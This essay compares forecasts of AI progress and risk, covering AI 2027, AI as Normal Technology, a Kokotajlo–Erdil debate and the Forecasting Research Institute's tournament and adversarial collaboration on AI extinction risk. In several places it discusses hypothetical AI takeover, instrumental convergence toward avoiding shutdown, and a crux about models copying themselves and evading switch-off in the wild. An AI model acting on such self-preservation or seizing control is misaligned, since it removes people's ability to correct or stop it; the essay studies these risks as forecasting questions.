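Two widely read works from April 2025 each develop one of these comparisons in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treats AI mainly as a researcher. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and describes how this might happen at a fictional company called OpenBrain.

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI helps its staff improve algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than they could alone. By March 2027, AI writes code better than the best human programmers, and algorithms improve about four times as fast as they would with human work alone. By the autumn, AI does the research as well, and progress is 50 times as fast, even though the hundreds of thousands of AIs doing the research are slowed by a shortage of chips for experiments. Superintelligence, meaning AI far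 better than people at every mental task, follows within months. The scenario has two endings, one in which companies and governments race ahead and AI takes over, and another in which they slow down and people keep control.

Four premises lead to this conclusion:

1. Today's methods, with more computing power and better training, will produce AI that can do the coding and then the rest of AI research.
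2. Automation makes research many times faster, even when chips are scarce.
3. Faster research soon removes AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something.
4. Once AI is superhuman, slow-moving factories, firms and laws won't delay its effects for decades.

Doubts about these premises compound. Someone who gives the first a 71% chance of being true, and the second a 71% chance if the first is true, is left with about a 50% chance that both are true.

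*AI 2027* uses the year its authors thought most likely, not their median. Their medians were later because they also gave some probability to a long series of later years. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He thinks a specific hypothesis is useful even when it is unlikely.

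Their views change most visibly in response to evidence about the speed of AI research. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up from AI at about 1.7 times, five months ahead of their scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. If AI took over most of the research and the pace hardly rose, that would be strong evidence against their view.

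### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals and firms then adopt the products and eventually reorganise their work around them.

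Invention, innovation and adoption are each slowed by different things. Researchers can slow invention by crowding into the same popular ideas. Innovation takes time because products must work reliably, and developers can learn only so fast where mistakes are dangerous. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, have to expand cautiously to gather the data that makes the cars safer. Adoption is slowest where errors can kill. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it, which gives hospitals good reason to be cautious.

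Their conclusion depends on these premises:

1. AI affects society when people deploy it, and a new ability in a laboratory changes little by itself.
2. The delays at each stage add up to decades.
3. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.
4. People stay in control, and more and more of their work consists of directing and checking AI.

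The third premise contradicts "AI 2027" most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this premise holds even if AI begins to improve itself. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees and argues that a shortage of data won't stop an intelligence explosion. If AI learned to do a job from ten examples instead of ten thousand, the outside world would hold it back much less.

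Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions, though they didn't attach probabilities to their forecasts. They expect AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best AI forecasting systems are now roughly level with superforecasters, so the prediction about forecasting could soon be seriously tested.

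They have also said that recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI with little human help, would count against the whole thesis. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past of this kind. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the framework survives self-improvement. Narayanan answers that many steps separate automating tasks from an intelligence explosion. In a note on how much of Anthropic's work AI now does, he points out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies release software only moderately faster. People still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He accepts that a fully closed loop, without those people, would be different.

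### What both sets of authors agree on

In July 2025, some authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought them together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

Much of the disagreement depends on what both sides call strong AGI. This means AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the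 world won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The two sides made similar forecasts for the rest of the decade. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" camp thought this only slightly more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

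The camps interpret benchmarks differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence that AI can replace a worker, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three agree there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they use some benchmarks to judge how close AI research is to being automated.

About half of the statement is about what to do. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They would all consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous. But Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think alignment is essential because they expect other safeguards to fail against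 superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more trust in other controls.

This was a consensus on near-term central estimates and on many policies, but not on the long term. Agreement about the near term also makes the two theories harder to test, because seeing something they both predicted favours neither. For instance, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a set of remarks to a panel of historians, describes people taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That may be true, but "AI 2027" also predicted ordinary adoption until strong AGI was close.

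Since then, the two camps' near-term forecasts have diverged. "AI 2027" now forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so the camps disagree about next year as well as the 2030s, which makes it easier to find out who is right.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is lead author on the GATE growth model and now works at Google DeepMind. They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Their main disagreement is over the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

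That gap is small for this field. Kokotajlo's odds are at least four times Erdil's, while the odds given by Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups differed 208-fold, although on another question. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would raise Erdil's probability to 50%, but it would also raise Kokotajlo's to at least 80%. During the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% for the next three years, and at 10% Kokotajlo's odds would be at least nine times his.

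Erdil attributes most of the gap to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data learn to use them so much better that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In the model above, this requires r to stay above 1 for a long time, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it would. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal.

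Erdil also expects impressive results soon. He thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online games shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Yet his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts are compatible because full automation can't happen until AI has learned every ability the work requires. Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and AI masters nine of them by 2028 and the tenth in 2040. A benchmark that weights each ability equally would show 90% in 2028, but an employer would still need a person for another 12 years. The missing ability may be one that people hardly notice in themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed how even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals.

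Benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to specify and mark, unlike much real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes estimates, extrapolated from benchmarks, of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, and compares them with what OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

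Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it doesn't contradict METR's estimate that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic. An AI system that can be trusted only with short tasks could still speed up a laboratory if it does thousands of them a day. The forecasts depend mainly on how soon AI acquires the abilities it still lacks. If AI research accelerates sharply, AI could acquire them within months, as Kokotajlo expects. Otherwise, it will first need more chips, more data and more practice in the real world, and 2040 is a reasonable guess.

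Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how AI would treat people if it far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that today's AI mostly seems nice. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But both believe that even a 20% chance of misaligned AI taking charge warrants a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if the US may need a global treaty.

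### Whether the split is about history

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technological change happens, and much less about the technology itself. They call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists think a radical transformation is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely.

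The strong version of the idea that progress accelerates is much older than today's AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals, and derived a general law of acceleration from it. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version. He accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that every new technology starts from a higher point, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who studies how electricity spread is looking at only one curve in Kurzweil's series, so the two could agree on every date and still expect different futures.

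According to Fisher and Severini, the camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone should try to predict, and what path technology follows over the long term. "AI 2027" and Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" hardly differ on the first question. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most mental work, although they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. The two works differ much more on the other two questions. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately decline to forecast the distant future, and compare the attempt to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also expect the future to resemble the past far more than "AI 2027" does.

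The workshop supports this explanation, because two days of searching turned up no strong disagreement about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. If the two sides had mainly disagreed about the technology, they should have found at least one. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

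But Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a technical question, which is how much faster AI research can go without more chips. Philosophy of history doesn't explain this disagreement, because Erdil takes explosive economic growth seriously and is not sceptical about transformation. It also doesn't explain why the "AI 2027" forecasts changed after a single measurement. Those forecasts give a probability for each outcome, so they are weakly transformationalist at most, and Fisher and Severini's criticism of inevitability mostly doesn't apply to them.

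Forecasters' views of history seem to matter most where measurements are missing. Without evidence on whether automated research runs into bottlenecks, Narayanan expects that it will, because earlier technologies did, while Kokotajlo expects AI to get past them. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is still wide enough to fit both views. At 1.3 times, AI would look like one more useful tool for researchers, but at 3 times it would be much harder to call normal. AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow the range, and Forethought's researchers discuss the case for making that data public.

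## What happened when opposed groups argued for weeks

A two-day workshop or a podcast leaves little time for changing minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has organized much longer debates. In 2022 it held a tournament in which participants discussed threats to humanity for four months, and in 2023 it asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to argue for eight weeks. Participants changed few of their forecasts in either project, but the second produced unusually detailed evidence about what divides the two sides.

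### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages, working in teams to improve their forecasts and written explanations. In the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Philip Tetlock's research team said it wanted explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The organisers offered money for accuracy and persuasion.

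The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, scoring higher the closer those predictions were. According to Hadshar, who co-wrote the Institute's account of the AI results, people who do well at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. But the method rewards participants for predicting what others believe, even if everyone is wrong about AI.

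The median forecasts of AI risk were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

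Different timelines explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So assuming AGI narrowed the difference from about ninefold to sixfold. (The comparison is rough, because the later question covered extinction from any cause.)

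Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. It is tempting to conclude that the better forecasters worry less, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. And on questions that have since resolved, accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

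The two groups agreed more about where to put money and researchers. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put nuclear weapons first only once, at the end of the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

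Some readers blamed the lack of persuasion on the format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a few months while discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another said that comment threads had never helped them learn from people they disagreed with. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

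### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their project partly to test these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

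In April and May 2023, the participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's positions and looked for cruxes. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

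| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The difference between the groups' medians, measured in odds, fell from about 333-fold to 208-fold, but little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is closer to what the organisers had hoped for. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell.

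The groups still disagreed when the question did not depend on whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### Whether they understood each other

The disagreement that remained after 80 hours does not seem to have come from misunderstanding. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that most of the case for AI risk is theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants worried about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI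 with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

The match wasn't perfect. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Some participants also said the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

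Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the concerned group put in well under half as many hours as the sceptics, and someone can repeat an argument accurately without thinking seriously about it.

### How much an answer is worth

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event occurred.

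Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. In one example, a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Her average forecast afterwards is still 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The average stays the same for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to end up lower should lower her forecast now. The measure therefore has to capture how far she moves in either direction, not the average change.

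It does this with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the crux happens and she now believes 6.2%. By her new estimate, dropping the old forecast of 25% improves her expected log score by

0.062 × log(0.062 / 0.25) + 0.938 × log(0.938 / 0.75) = 0.0536

using logarithms to base 10. If the crux doesn't happen, the same calculation with 29.7% gives an improvement of 0.0025. Weighted by the chance of each result, the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. In general,

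VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here U is the catastrophe, C is the crux, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the improvement in expected log score from moving to the new forecast.

For comparison, an oracle who told her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% as much to her. The best question for the median concerned participant was also worth about 5% of an oracle. For the median sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% of an oracle, but an oracle is worth much less to someone who is already 99.9% sure of the answer.

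### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. Value of discrimination measures how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. Disagreement here means how much each person's log score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other were right. A negative value means they expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

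By this measure, the strongest shared crux was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The researchers compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and this was the best crux for 49 of them. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, known by the aliases Blake and Yael, the forecasts of catastrophe were:

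| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root, which gives about 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points once the answer is known, a reduction of 5.35%. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points. The figures differ because 5.35% is the reduction in disagreement on the log-score measure, which the researchers seem to have applied to the gap in percentage points. By either calculation, the best shared crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

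If AI turns out to have these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. They expect to agree slightly more overall only because the more likely result is that nobody finds such abilities, in which case Yael would worry less. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave only a 1% chance that such abilities would be found.

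Some of this was bound to happen. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If two people knew of a likely event that would bring their forecasts together, their forecasts would already be closer. The researchers also tested one crux at a time and didn't ask participants how they would react to several surprises in a row, which might move them much further.

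### What each side wanted to know

The two groups mostly wanted answers to different questions. The concerned participants cared most about alignment. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a solution in theory. Both groups' median estimate of the chance of such a solution by 2030 was 5%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast if one appeared.

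Sceptics looked for evidence of harm, or at least of the means to cause it. They would learn most from progress in technology that could kill everyone, or from an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3%, though sceptics gave such a pair of disasters only about a 1 in 400 chance.

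Some popular questions had no informational value for the median person on either side. These included whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government will require AI systems to be tested before release. Many participants thought 4% growth would be neither very surprising nor clearly connected with AI risk.

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was about its own peers. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, will have halved their estimates. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would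 not change.

The groups would move closer if alignment researchers became less worried, but learning whether this had happened was expected to push them apart. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would lower their forecast from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so on average the gap between the two forecasts would grow from 30 points to about 33.

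Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only if surprising evidence appeared, rather than simply planning to follow their friends. Relying on trusted people in this way still makes agreement harder, because each side expects the other's experts to change their minds for bad reasons.

### Agreement over a thousand years

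The groups' forecasts were closer when the questions covered a longer period and included disasters short of extinction. The groups already agreed on one important step, that AI is likely to surpass people's mental abilities in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. They defined severe harm as extinction, a fall in the world's population of more than half, or people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

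| Median chance of severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics expect most of it later. Answers to the tournament's follow-up questions had shown a similar pattern. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2200 was only a little more than twice as high (7% against 3%).

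The 40% and 30% estimates are close partly because they combine very different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about a large fall in well-being from human misuse of AI, at 4% compared with 2%. So the two groups roughly agree that AI could go badly wrong within a thousand years, but they expect different disasters at different times.

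The two groups were furthest apart on when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Sceptics expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but not to take over for another 350 years. They explained that the last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones, and that power over the physical world requires robots, which could take much longer. They also thought that people might choose not to use such AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

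Even agreement about the economy might not settle the argument. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But members of each group disagreed with one another about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten people thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took fast growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

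The word "sceptic" can also mislead. Several members of the group considered themselves worried about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." By that standard, the median sceptic already saw a high risk that AI would kill most of humanity this century.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement isn't specific to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be wiped out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will stay safe alongside something smarter than themselves.

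Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with an even chance and independent of the others, the chance of extinction is 3%. A worried person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and five of those under the same assumptions put the chance of extinction at 97%. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and the answer depends almost entirely on which list the forecaster writes.

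The researchers also found that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics preferred to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Two readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a real difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. The other suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, so the forecast could lead to the style of argument rather than result from it.

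The collaboration covered only AI, so it can't answer these questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This offers some support for a general difference in outlook, but it doesn't show where that difference comes from.

### How far the results reach

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they can't represent the field. In the tournament, which didn't select people for extreme views, the experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction by 2100 was only about eight times the superforecasters'. The group was also too small to rank many of the cruxes reliably.

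A more basic problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had started to take AI seriously. Their answers also changed when they had more time to think. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if there were two escalating AI disasters by 2030 was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, which was below their original forecast, though one person answered 90% and another 6%.

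### The search for better cruxes

The small value of the best shared crux might only mean that nobody had found the right question. In *Conditional Trees*, a project that overlapped with the collaboration, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person forecast the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that forecast and had at least a 10% chance of happening. An interviewer could then ask what would matter next if one of those events happened, building a tree of possible futures.

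The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would affect their forecast of extinction, and did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative in the sample, but that difference was not statistically significant.

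One of the best questions was whether AI systems will take away many people's basic freedoms by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It was worth 3.55% of an oracle on average, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. The platforms are easy to beat, though, because their users choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for cruxes.

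The method therefore finds much better questions than the usual ones, but their answers would still provide only a few per cent of the information that certainty would. The main comparison used only superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, so it measured what would inform one side rather than what would reduce the disagreement. When McCaslin and colleagues looked at experts and superforecasters separately, they found the same pattern as in the collaboration. Both groups learned from questions about concrete harm, but questions about alignment mattered much more to the experts.

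### The cruxes so far

Most of the collaboration's cruxes don't resolve until 2030. One is whether AI will by then be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem, the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%.

On this question the sceptics expected more of AI than their opponents did, but both groups said the answer would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. The median sceptic would put the chance at 0.12% after such a solution and 0.10% without one. The median concerned participant would put it at 20% with one and about 24% without.

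Another crux was whether an AI system will forecast more accurately in 2030 than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. AI is already near that threshold, since the best systems are now about level with a typical superforecaster, but the median of ten is harder to beat because individual errors partly cancel out. If AI beats it, the median sceptic expected to change their estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the median concerned participant expected to change theirs to 26%.

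## Forecasts that are hard to test and questions read in different ways

Most of those cruxes will have an answer by 2030, but timelines are harder to check. If someone gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030 and it doesn't, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Two timelines can also look far apart because the forecasters had different events in mind, or because researchers asked them the question differently.

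### Five years without AGI

Suppose Priya and Sam both think the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year until it arrives. Priya's median is 5 years away and Sam's is 25, so the yearly chance is about 13% for Priya and 2.7% for Sam. If the median is m years away, the chance of no AGI within t years is 2^(−t/m). Over the first five years, that chance is 50% for Priya (2^(−1)) and 87% for Sam (2^(−0.2)).

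If those five years pass without AGI, the likelihood ratio in Sam's favour is only 0.87 / 0.50, or about 1.7. Someone who initially thought Sam and Priya equally likely to be right would then give Sam about a 64% chance. The ratio would take ten years without AGI to reach three and almost 21 years to reach ten. If AGI did arrive within five years, the ratio in Priya's favour would still be only 3.9, because Sam had given it a 13% chance.

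Priya can also keep moving her date back without changing her mind. After five years without AGI, she still puts the yearly chance at 13%, so her median is still five years away. An onlooker who starts by giving the two theories equal weight has a median of about 10 years. After the same five years, the onlooker gives Sam's theory more weight, and the median is another 13 years away. The onlooker's date has moved back eight years, compared with five for Priya, without any mistake in reasoning.

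Forecasters can test their views against each other much faster by predicting milestones on the way to AGI. Suppose Priya gives a milestone an 80% chance of happening within two years and Sam gives it 20%. Whether or not it happens, the result would favor one of them by a likelihood ratio of four, compared with 1.25 from two years of waiting for AGI itself.

A milestone can help show which forecasters are right only if they disagree about when it will be reached, and they often don't disagree about high benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores. But someone can forecast high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. According to Epoch AI, how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI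 is a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland and the founders of the AI company Mechanize, so another record score would be weak evidence about which of them is right.

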